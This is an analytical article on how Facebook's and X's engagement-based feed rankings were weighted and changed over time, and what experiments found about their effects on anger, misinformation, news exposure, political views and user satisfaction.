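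The data from X do not show a clear decline. AI-generated items kept their disproportionate share of viral posts in most months, with peaks in mid-2024 and mid-2025, while their number grew. This is slightly stronger evidence than it looks, because the virality share of a kind of post tends to fall as it becomes more common, even if its appeal stays the same. Suppose an AI image is always twice as likely to go viral as any other image. When AI makes 5% of the images in the sample, its virality share is 1.9. When it makes 40%, the share is only 1.43, because the formula compares AI images with the average for all images, many of which are now AI-generated.

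Better tools may have made AI-generated posts novel again. Chrysidis and colleagues found that the number of these posts often jumped after the release of a new image or video generator, and each generation of tools can produce scenes that the last one could not. The monthly figures may therefore combine a loss of interest in old styles with the arrival of new ones. Viewers may also like videos that resemble ones they have already seen. WeChat's users clicked more on familiar topics, and someone who enjoyed one cat melodrama may want another. To learn whether viewers tire of similar videos or seek them out, researchers would need to follow the same viewers over time, measure how closely each new video resembled the ones they had watched, and see whether they kept watching.

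Even if viewers tire of these posts, payments to creators could keep the supply coming for some time. A creator who spends almost nothing on each video can drop a formula that has stopped working and start another channel, but the platform still has to deal with the bored viewers. Halprin gave a similar reason for refusing to pay for emotionally manipulative videos, saying they put some viewers off the channel and perhaps off YouTube altogether.

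## How Facebook changed its ranking after 2018

The weights in a ranking formula affect what people post, much as payments do, but companies rarely publish them. Facebook's weights became public in 2021, after Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and to Congress. The documents and Facebook's announcements show what the company changed and why, and what its staff thought of the results.

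### Meaningful social interactions

In January 2018 Facebook announced that it would favour posts likely to start conversations, particularly between friends and relatives. In *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), Adam Mosseri, who ran the feed, warned publishers and businesses that their posts would probably reach fewer people. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wrote that his product teams' goal would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than talking to each other, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

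*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on the leaked documents, reports that Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Likes, comments and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been posting less about their own lives for years. Staff feared that users would eventually leave. They never established why activity had fallen, but suspected that professionally made videos were crowding out posts by individuals.

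The staff had little more than a month to decide how much each action should count. CNN's account, Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, describes how they did it. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which responses to their posts they found meaningful. They also used experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments to predict how much more the people behind them would post. A "meaningful" interaction was therefore partly one that led someone to post again. The resulting points, known inside the company as MSI, were:

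| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, such as "love" or "angry" | 5 |
| Reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. Many people surveyed put little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. A reshare with a sentence added still earned 30 times as many points as a like.

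Facebook used the points to measure its success, and it ordered the feed to produce as many of them as it could. To see how this can reorder two posts, suppose that every 1,000 viewers would respond to them as follows:

| | A friend's holiday photographs | A provocative political post |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 60 | 10 |
| Reactions | 4 | 12 |
| Reshares without text | 0 | 3 |
| Significant comments | 2 | 8 |
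| Total actions | 66 | 33 |
| Points | 60 + 20 + 0 + 60 = 140 | 10 + 60 + 15 + 240 = 325 |

The photographs get twice as many responses, but the political post earns more than twice as many points, mostly from eight comments. The multipliers could reverse this order. If all the responses to the political post were between strangers, it would earn 97.5 points and fall behind the photographs. If they were between members of the same group, it would earn 162.5 and stay ahead. The formula therefore gave less weight to quarrels between strangers, but it counted an angry argument between friends as much as a warm conversation.

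### What staff, publishers and parties reported

The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Hagey and Horwitz report that time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but according to an internal note that Metz describes, time spent looking at the feed rose during 2018. Both could be true if people watched less video elsewhere on Facebook. By early 2019, the ranking team had concluded that pursuing meaningful social interactions (MSI) no longer led people to visit more often.

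Complaints about what the formula rewarded began in its first year. In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, wrote to a Facebook official that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His example was the BuzzFeed post "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which had 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed had its own interest in the matter, because its traffic from all sources had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year.

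Facebook's researchers found some support for Peretti's complaint. In November 2018 one of them reported that links to BuzzFeed and 13 other popular publishers and sites got more clicks when the comments beneath them were more negative. Arguments may attract clicks, but a provocative story could also cause both the negative comments and the clicks. In other memos, data scientists wrote that misinformation, abuse and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

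Political parties told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. The parties had an obvious motive to blame Facebook for their attacks on rivals. Spain was also in a dispute over Catalan independence, which would have made its politics angrier under any ranking. But the parties' accounts are consistent with the scoring formula, under which attacks that provoke long comments earn the most points.

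### Cutting the value of anger

In 2017, when Facebook was trying to get people to interact more, it began counting each reaction emoji as five likes. It later reduced these weights, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) in The Washington Post. Facebook cut all reactions to four likes in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, it cut "angry" to zero and set "love" and "sad" at two likes.

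Staff had argued for a cut well before then. In 2019 data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on low-quality political news, political and health misinformation, and abuse. That year managers rejected a plan to value emotions differently, partly because they were reluctant to judge between them. Some employees pointed out that anger can also sustain protests against corrupt governments. The case that finally succeeded included research showing that people disliked angry reactions to their own posts. According to Metz, staff also asked the communications department whether a value of zero or half a point would be easier to defend in public.

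People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 11 billion clicks on "love" and 63 billion likes. At five points each, the angry clicks would have been worth about 2.1 billion points and the "love" clicks 55 billion. Yet Facebook's data scientists found that after Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Such a small change in total points could matter because angry reactions were concentrated on particular posts. In the example, the political post would lose 60 points but still lead by 265 to 140.

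High engagement could also overwhelm Facebook's attempts to demote harmful posts. A typical post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. Facebook often demoted a post by halving its score, so a post that scored a billion could still reach the top of any feed after being demoted.

### Reshares and unfamiliar posts

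The reshare weight is the part of the formula most closely connected to novelty. Without reshares or recommendations, people see posts only from the friends, pages and groups they have chosen. When a friend reshares a post, it reaches people who may never have heard of its author, and each additional reshare takes it further from the author's own audience. Raising the reshare weight therefore spreads posts by strangers further.

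In April 2019 a Facebook data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", which reach viewers who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. He argued that harmful posts could spread this way before the company caught them. Staff later turned to a part of the formula called "downstream MSI", which ranked a post higher if people further along the chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. Suppose a significant comment is worth 30 points and a viewer has a 1% chance of writing one, which adds 0.3 points to the post's score. If the viewer also has a 2% chance of resharing the post to friends who would write two such comments between them, that adds 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. Most of the score then comes from what other people might do with the post, even if this viewer has little interest in it.

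Early tests showed that reducing this component for political and health posts also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. After meeting with Zuckerberg, she wrote that he was open to testing the idea, but that the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

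A post by an unfamiliar author is not necessarily novel to the user. A keen gardener, for example, may see a stranger's post about roses because a gardening friend reshared it. In the WeChat experiment, friends' shares brought people only slightly more articles on unfamiliar topics than the algorithm did. The Facebook research in these accounts shows that the company could control how far posts travelled from their authors. It did not measure novelty to the user, so it can't show that posts spread through reshares because they were new to people.

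In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, accused the Journal of "cherry-picking selective quotes" to suggest that the company ignored inconvenient research. He also argued that some proposed fixes had drawbacks that outweighed their benefits. His post dealt with vaccines and well-being and did not discuss the ranking weights. His objection has some merit, since a memo may record only one team's opinion, and outsiders saw only the documents that Haugen had taken. It is a weaker answer to criticism of the weights, because Facebook had already made some of the changes its staff wanted.

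### The 2020 election experiments

Outside researchers got a better test of reshares during the 2020 US election, when they ran experiments on Facebook and Instagram with Meta's staff. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. Andrew Guess of Princeton was the lead author of the papers on reshares and chronological feeds.

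In one experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, the researchers removed all reshared posts from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for three months. Political news in those feeds fell by more than half. Content from untrustworthy sources, which had made up about 2.6% of the average feed, fell by 30.6%. People also clicked and reacted less. These results support the staff's concern about reshares, as does a separate study of how posts spread during the election. In the Annenberg School for Communication's *A New Study Uncovers How Information Spread on Facebook*, Sandra González-Bailón, one of the researchers, estimates that about 1% of users accounted for most reshares of misinformation.

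But the group without reshares also knew less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the group down to about the 47th percentile. In *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (Princeton SPIA, 2023), Guess said that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones. Removing reshares therefore removed some misinformation but more reliable news.

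The researchers found no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. They could have detected a change of about 0.03 standard deviations. Affective polarization in the United States grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over the 40 years to 2020, or roughly 0.03 a year, so the experiment can't rule out a small effect that builds up over several years. The experiment also left the feeds of participants' friends unchanged, so it could not show what would happen if everyone stopped seeing reshares.

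The other experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some of about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users. Participants who kept Facebook's ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform than the average US user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 20% less time on Facebook than the ranked group, which is the loss mentioned earlier. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* notes that participants with a chronological feed spent more time on TikTok and YouTube instead.

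On Facebook, the chronological feed had 43% less uncivil content, 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more untrustworthy content. Again, there was no detectable effect on polarization or political knowledge. Results may differ on other platforms. In a later experiment with nearly 5,000 X users, described in Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, turning on the ranked feed moved users' opinions to the right, and the effect persisted after they returned to a chronological feed.

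### Emergency measures during the experiment

For much of its duration, the study compared the chronological feed with a temporarily altered version of Facebook's ordinary ranking. Around the election, the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that these changes altered the comparison group's feed and that the study's paper did not report them. Using a separate dataset from Meta, they found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

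If the emergency measures cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24%, the feed would otherwise have contained 1/0.76 = 1.32 times as much. The chronological feed had 1.69 times as much as the ranked feed, so by this rough calculation its excess would have been about 28% without the measures, rather than 69%. The true correction is uncertain because the measures did not cover the whole experiment and the two studies defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge both problems and add that a surge of election misinformation may have affected their estimate.

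Guess and his co-authors had written that the results might differ "if a different content ranking system were used". This caveat supports reading the finding as a comparison with the feed Facebook ran at the time, but the finding is still not a good guide to Facebook's usual ranking. The criticism matters less for the reshare experiment, because both groups kept a ranked feed and so both probably got the emergency measures.

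### Less news, then more

In February 2021 Facebook began to reduce political content for a small share of users in a few countries. Stepanov, who had proposed the wider cut to downstream MSI, announced the tests with a colleague in *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), saying that people did not want politics to take over their feeds. The company later reported that political content made up about 3% of what US users saw. The share was 13.5% for the Facebook users in the 2020 experiments, but they were heavy users in an election season.

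In some tests that August, Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts, and more to the chance that a user would give negative feedback. People in the tests said they saw less content they did not find valuable, and the company applied the change worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it gave more weight to content that people in surveys called informative or worth their time, and took steps to avoid showing several political posts in a row.

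Facebook had also tried a harsher change, demoting all content on "sensitive" topics. The Washington Times (2023) reports that Facebook found in an internal analysis that this came at a "high and inefficient cost". According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Social Media Today, views of publishers Facebook rated as high quality, such as CNN and Fox News, fell more than views of less trusted outlets. Complaints about misinformation rose, and donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell. By the summer of 2022 the company had chosen the more gradual approach.

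For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 national US news organisations, from January 2016 to 13 February 2025. They used the reactions to each post as a proxy for how many people saw it. Average reactions per post fell by 78%, from about 2,400 in the year to March 2021 to about 520 between June 2023 and April 2024, although the organisations posted about as often. Over the same period, reactions to 21 other pages, such as those of Netflix, Walmart and the National Football League, rose by 78%.

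The fall looks larger because it is measured from the year to March 2021, which included a presidential election, when people react to news more. Posts averaged about 1,550 reactions in the two years before April 2020, and the fall from that level is still about two-thirds. The biggest drops came close to the dates when Facebook extended its restrictions. Comparison with the other pages helps to rule out a general decline in Facebook use, but it can't show how much interest in news would have faded after the election anyway.

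Low-quality outlets lost the most reactions. Over the whole nine years they averaged 2,924 reactions per post, compared with 915 for high-quality outlets, but during the restrictions all groups fell to similar levels. This seems to conflict with Facebook's internal finding that high-quality publishers lost more views. That finding probably concerns the harsher demotion that the company abandoned. It was also based on views and Facebook's own ratings, whereas Talaga and colleagues used reactions and outside ratings.

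In January 2025 Meta ended its demotion of political content as part of changes that Zuckerberg presented as "more speech and fewer mistakes". The company also ended its US fact-checking programme, which drew more attention. In *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation*, psychoftech argues that the ranking changes probably mattered more, since by one estimate fact-checkers completed only 302 checks in the US in January 2020.

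Average reactions to news posts rose from about 630 to 1,190 around the time of the reversal, and the increase was confined to low- and medium-quality outlets. Talaga and colleagues could not tell whether the new ranking or the start of Donald Trump's second term caused the increase. They estimated the turning point at 9 December 2024, about a month before Meta's announcement, though the margin of error includes the announcement date. The data end five weeks after the announcement, so the increase may not have lasted.

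The effect of changing Facebook's default setting for political content also reversed. In September 2024, users who changed the default could expect to see more politics, but by May 2025 they could change it to see less.

In October 2026 Facebook went further and let people tell a chatbot in plain language which interests to add to or remove from their feed (Hutchinson 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). The company will follow these requests only "within reason" (Bell 2026, *Don't like your Facebook feed?*). Someone who asks for less politics but comments on every political post will give Facebook conflicting signals about what to show them.

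## What engagement-based ranking showed Twitter users, and what they wanted

Facebook's users can now ask for what they want to see, but the company does not publish how often their requests conflict with what they respond to. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict on Twitter by comparing the tweets its ranking picked for 806 people with the tweets those people said they wanted.

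The participants were American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, each installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while hiding the page from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If they considered a tweet political, they also judged whether its author was hostile to political opponents, and how it made them feel about their own side and the other one.

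### Angrier tweets, and slightly more welcome ones

The table gives the difference between the two feeds on each rating, in standard deviations of that rating in the chronological feed. A positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

| What participants rated | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
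| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | |
| Hostility to political opponents | | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make a typical tweet from the ranked feed angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. The gap in expressed anger was wider among political tweets. All the other effects were smaller, and the difference in how much people wanted the tweets overall was tiny. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, reasoning that a platform wants its users to come back. But readers reported more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

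Twitter had already found in its own experiments that people spent longer on the site with the ranked feed. Yet the participants wanted the ranked feed's tweets only slightly more than the chronological feed's, and they wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's political tweets. Time spent was therefore a poor measure of whether they valued the political tweets.

Readers may misjudge an author's emotions, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets, with similar results. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more likely to be Democrats. They also had to consider every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past. Because they did this at a single moment, the results don't show whether these feelings last.

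The audit did not measure novelty. Participants were not asked whether they already knew a tweet's content, and surprise was not one of the four emotions measured. Recency probably does not explain the extra anger, because the chronological feed already contained the newest tweets from the accounts people followed. Novelty to the user is harder to rule out. The ranked feed also contained tweets from accounts people did not follow, which may have differed more from what they usually read, and an angry tweet may be about something that has only just become known.

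Researchers could separate the effects of emotion and novelty by comparing equally angry tweets that differ in how closely they resemble what each person has already read. They would need a good record of that reading, which ten tweets from each feed can't provide. The audit is good evidence that the ranked feed contained more anger, but without this comparison we can't tell whether novelty contributed.

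### Ranking by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't want more like it. They then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about twenty, breaking ties at random. Someone who wanted more like eight of the tweets and was indifferent to seven would get those eight and two of the seven.

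This feed was happier than Twitter's ranked feed, and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile. But almost all of the political improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, so readers seem to have wanted less hostility mainly from their opponents. How readers felt about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

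When several tweets had the same score, the researchers put those without hostility first instead of choosing at random. This version contained far less hostility and did not increase the share of tweets from the reader's own side. Both versions could draw only on a pool of twenty tweets, half of which were there because Twitter expected them to get engagement. A platform could search millions of posts for polite ones from the other side.

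Platforms can't ask people about every post, so they train models to predict how users would answer a survey. According to the Cunningham workshop, which Milli and colleagues cite, many companies already include these predictions in their rankings, and this can help keep users. But survey answers are rare compared with clicks, and engagement still has the most influence on rankings.

People's descriptions of themselves can also mislead. Park found that the news categories users chose in an app only partly matched the categories they clicked most, though the match was better than chance. Some of the mismatch may come from people describing the reader they would like to be.

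Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce this problem by having people choose news for somebody else. They interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who had said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources in a mock feed. Each then arranged a feed for an invented person. Participants found these feeds more satisfying than one designed to maximise engagement, and the feeds had more reliable sources. Participants prioritised trustworthiness and diversity but also kept posts the invented person would find entertaining or relevant.

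People choosing for someone else may avoid one bias but introduce another, since they may recommend worthier reading than they would enjoy themselves. The researchers also left out the four people who showed no gap between what they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study can't show how common the gap is. They also didn't have anyone use the feeds for a month, which would show whether people keep reading what they approve of.

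### How a longer visit can leave someone worse off

People who act on impulse can spend more time on a feed they don't much want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* and compare it to eating potato chips at a party. A host who sees an empty bowl may refill it, although the guest who emptied it hoped someone would take it away.

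In the model, a user makes decisions in two ways. Considered judgement weighs whether a visit is worthwhile, while impulse reacts only to the post on the screen. If a post appeals to impulse, the user moves on to the next one without thinking about whether to stop. Four numbers describe a visit:

- v is the average value of a post to the user's considered judgement, for as long as the user still wants to read.
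- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time a post takes.
- q is the chance, after each post, that the user still wants another on reflection.
- p is the chance that a post tempts the user to continue on impulse.

A user with a q of 0.8 wants five posts on average, because 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. After that, the user gets nothing more from the feed but keeps going for as long as each post tempts them, which adds p/(1 − p) posts on average. Each of these extra posts costs W, because the user could have been doing something else. The averages are therefore:

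posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a platform tests two changes to its feed. The first raises q by showing posts that hold the user's real interest for longer. The second raises p by showing posts that are harder to stop reading.

| | Before | Interest lasts longer | Harder to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
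| p | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Posts the user wanted | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Extra posts read on impulse | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Total posts read | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Benefit to the user | 4 | 7 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the visit from six posts to nine. The platform would judge them equally successful, though one nearly doubles the benefit to the user and the other removes most of it. Counting clicks doesn't help if people click on both what they value and what tempts them. Kleinberg and colleagues assume the platform is trying to make its users happy, so the mistake can occur without any conflict between users and advertisers.

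The mistake may go unnoticed for a long time. If the platform keeps raising p, visits grow to 9.9 posts at a p of 0.83, where the user's benefit is only about 0.1. At 0.85 the benefit is negative, and a user who can foresee this stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They prove that when p is the only thing a platform can change, the value of p that produces the longest visits leaves the user with no benefit.

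Tempting posts can be good for users if they are also more valuable. Suppose v starts at 1.2 and rises by 0.08 for each 0.1 added to p, with q still at 0.8. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 doubles the user's benefit from 1 to 2, but raising it to 0.8 cuts the benefit to 0.2. Visits lengthen throughout, from five posts to six and then nine. A platform that tested only values of p up to 0.5 would correctly conclude that longer visits meant happier users in that range, but it would make users worse off if it kept raising p.

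How often people return may be a better clue than how long they stay, because people use considered judgement when deciding whether to visit. In the model W is fixed, but in life people have better alternatives on some evenings than on others. With the figures in the table, the user would originally visit whenever W was below 1.67. This limit rises to 1.78 when interest lasts longer and falls to 1.11 when the feed is harder to stop reading. The number of visits would therefore distinguish the two changes, although a short experiment might miss the difference while people were still learning what the new feed was like.

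The model uses no data, and it treats a user's considered judgement as their real view, which someone who enjoys spending an hour idly might dispute. It also assumes that posts are equally appealing on average no matter how many the user has already seen.

### A startling post with nothing in it

That last assumption matters for novelty, but the model still helps explain why a novel post can be popular and worthless. A realistic video of a whale in a swimming pool, for example, might make people want to see what comes next but give them nothing they value. If such posts replace one in five posts in the original feed, p rises from 0.5 to 0.6 because they always tempt the user to continue, and v falls from 2 to 1.6 because they have no value. The average visit lengthens from 6 posts to 6.5, while the benefit falls from 4 to 1.5.

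Now suppose the novel posts are just as tempting but also useful, each worth 4, twice as much as an ordinary post. The average visit is still 6.5 posts, but the benefit rises to 5.5. Users behave the same way in both cases, so a program that ranks by that behaviour would promote the whale and the useful post equally.

Familiar posts, such as a tenth cat video, can tempt people in the same way. On WeChat, people clicked less on unfamiliar topics, so a novel post may not tempt them at all. If a whale in a pool appeals to people only because it is novel, p should fall as they see more posts like it, and the platform will need new oddities to keep visits long.

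### What X has published about its ranking

Twitter published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, a month after the audit, and X has published newer versions since. A commentary published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University described the 2023 code as a standard engagement-prediction system and noted that the release left out the trained models and the data behind them. Outsiders could see how the system combined its predictions but could not run it to learn why a particular tweet appeared.

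Twitter explained on its blog that, for each request, it collected about 1,500 candidate tweets and used a model to predict the chance of ten kinds of engagement with each one. On average, half of the tweets in the ranked For You feed came from accounts the user did not follow.

Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the weights Twitter used to rank tweets. A like counted for 0.5, a retweet for 1 and a reply for 13.5. A reply that the tweet's author then engaged with counted for 75. A 1% chance of a reply added as much to a tweet's score as a 27% chance of a like. CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, described a reply as worth 27 retweets, but these weights make it worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets.

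High weights for replies matter because people often reply to things they dislike. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 American users in September and October 2024. They used a language model to score posts for 19 values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the scores with the values each user professed. Posts from accounts that users followed matched the users' own values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values that made a post more likely to reach the For You feed had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The comparison covered only followed accounts, so posts by strangers can't explain the gap.

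The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study Republicans' correlation was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats reply to posts they object to, which leads the system to show them more such posts. Democrats' replies did not match their values, although people's likes and reposts did. But only about 65 of the 961 recorded acts of engagement (6.8%) were replies, which the researchers acknowledge is too few to establish the explanation.

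X published a rebuilt system in January 2026, based on technology from Grok, the language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. PPC Land reported that Musk promised to publish updates every four weeks. In the version released in May 2026, the model predicts 19 actions, and blocking or reporting an author lowers a post's score, according to an online guide by dicemanorama (2026). The 13 August release added the weights in use. Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, notes that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it. People probably copy links to send them to someone, so this weight rewards posts that people want to pass on, whether because they are useful or outrageous.

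### Where the code favours what is new

Some parts of the system favour recency or novelty directly, whatever the user is likely to do:

| Part of the system | What it does | What kind of newness it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Age filter | Removes posts older than a set limit | Recency |
| Filter for posts already seen | Removes posts the user has already had on screen | Novelty to the user, but only by removing exact repeats |
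| Out-of-network search | Finds posts by accounts the user does not follow | Unfamiliar authors, often on familiar subjects |
| Limit on repeated authors | Lowers the score of an author's second post, and of the third still further | A wider range of authors |

The filter for posts already seen is the most literal attempt at novelty, but it would let through ten different posts about the same football match. The out-of-network search goes further, but in 2023 it found strangers' tweets through the people a user followed and through users with similar tastes. It also sorted accounts and tweets into about 145,000 communities of interest. The strangers' tweets shown to a football fan would therefore mostly have been about football. X's summary of the newer system still describes ranking posts by predicted engagement, and a model that learns from someone's past behaviour will often predict that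 they will engage with more of the same.

The limit on repeated authors multiplies the score of an author's second post by a fraction, and the score of the third by the square of that fraction. If the fraction were 0.5, three posts scoring 0.30, 0.28 and 0.26 would drop to 0.30, 0.14 and 0.065. A stranger's post scoring 0.15 would then rank above two of them. The rule gives users a wider range of authors, though those authors may all be saying the same thing. Social Media Today points out that followers may also miss many of a frequent poster's updates. Antipov reports that the August code includes bonuses for new authors and measures against a monotonous feed, which suggests that X does not expect predicted engagement alone to produce enough variety.

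The May code also multiplies the scores of out-of-network posts by a separate factor, so a factor below 1 would favour authors the user already follows. Which tendency is stronger depends on the settings and the user, and the code alone isn't enough to determine how novel the resulting feeds are.

### Switching the ranked feed on and off

Changing people's feeds is a better way to learn how the ranking affects them. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Before it began, 76% had used the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, unlike the academics who ran the 2020 experiments with Meta.

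Among the 1,206 people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one became 0.14 standard deviations more engaged. Their opinions on policy and current events also moved 0.12 standard deviations to the right on a combined measure. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Neither party loyalty nor affective polarization changed detectably. Among the 3,759 people who had started on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one had no significant effect on any of these outcomes.

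Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed contained more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news organisations, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those accounts then stay in the chronological feed. Once-unfamiliar accounts become part of what the user normally reads, so exposure to something new can have effects that outlast its novelty.

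The evidence for this step is limited. The researchers could see whom people followed for only 556 of the users who started on the chronological feed. Of these, 11.7% of those who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not, a difference of about ten people. The asymmetry may also come from differences between the groups, since people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may respond differently from those who kept the default. Nobody in the experiment switched the ranked feed on and then off again, which would have tested persistence directly.

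If the explanation is right, the earlier audit by Milli and colleagues would understate how much the ranking had changed what people saw. The chronological feeds it used for comparison would already have contained accounts that people had found through the ranked feed.

The two studies' findings on hostility also seem to conflict. Single tweets made people feel worse about the other side, but seven weeks of the ranked feed did not. The feelings may fade quickly, or people may have settled views that a few hostile tweets reinforce only briefly. Facebook's ranked feed also had no detectable effect on polarization in the 2020 experiments.

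Removing the ranking may also change whose posts receive attention. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that with a chronological feed, people would engage less on average but would spread their engagement more evenly over accounts they already respond to. The ranked feed concentrates engagement on the accounts that similar users favour. A chronological feed could therefore give people more variety among familiar accounts but make them less likely to come across unfamiliar ones.

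### When the most active users set the order

Gauthier and colleagues changed the whole feed, so they could not tell which part of the ranking mattered. To study one possible cause, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a much simpler ranking in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. People saw a list of news articles, clicked on one, and could then "highlight" it, which stood for a like or a share. Each click added 1 point to an article's popularity, and a highlight added a bonus of up to 100. More popular articles ranked higher for the next visitor.

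The researchers first found that participants clicked more on articles near the top and on those that matched their politics, and that people with more extreme views highlighted more often. The bonus for highlights therefore gives people with extreme views more influence over the ranking. Suppose 100 moderates click on one article and five highlight it, while 40 committed partisans click on another and eight highlight it. At one point per click and no bonus, the moderates' article leads 100 to 40. With a bonus of 100 points per highlight, the partisans' article leads 840 to 600, and moderates find it at the top, where people click most.

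The ranking could also be personalised, so that the activity of each group (left-wing, centrist or right-wing) counted less, or not at all, towards the lists the other groups saw. In simulations of 250 users each, strong personalisation combined with a large bonus led users to read more extreme articles and widened the gap between what the left and the right read. The results of a second experiment with human participants matched this prediction. That experiment changed the bonus and the personalisation together, so only the simulations can separate their effects. It measured what people clicked on and did not test whether their opinions changed.

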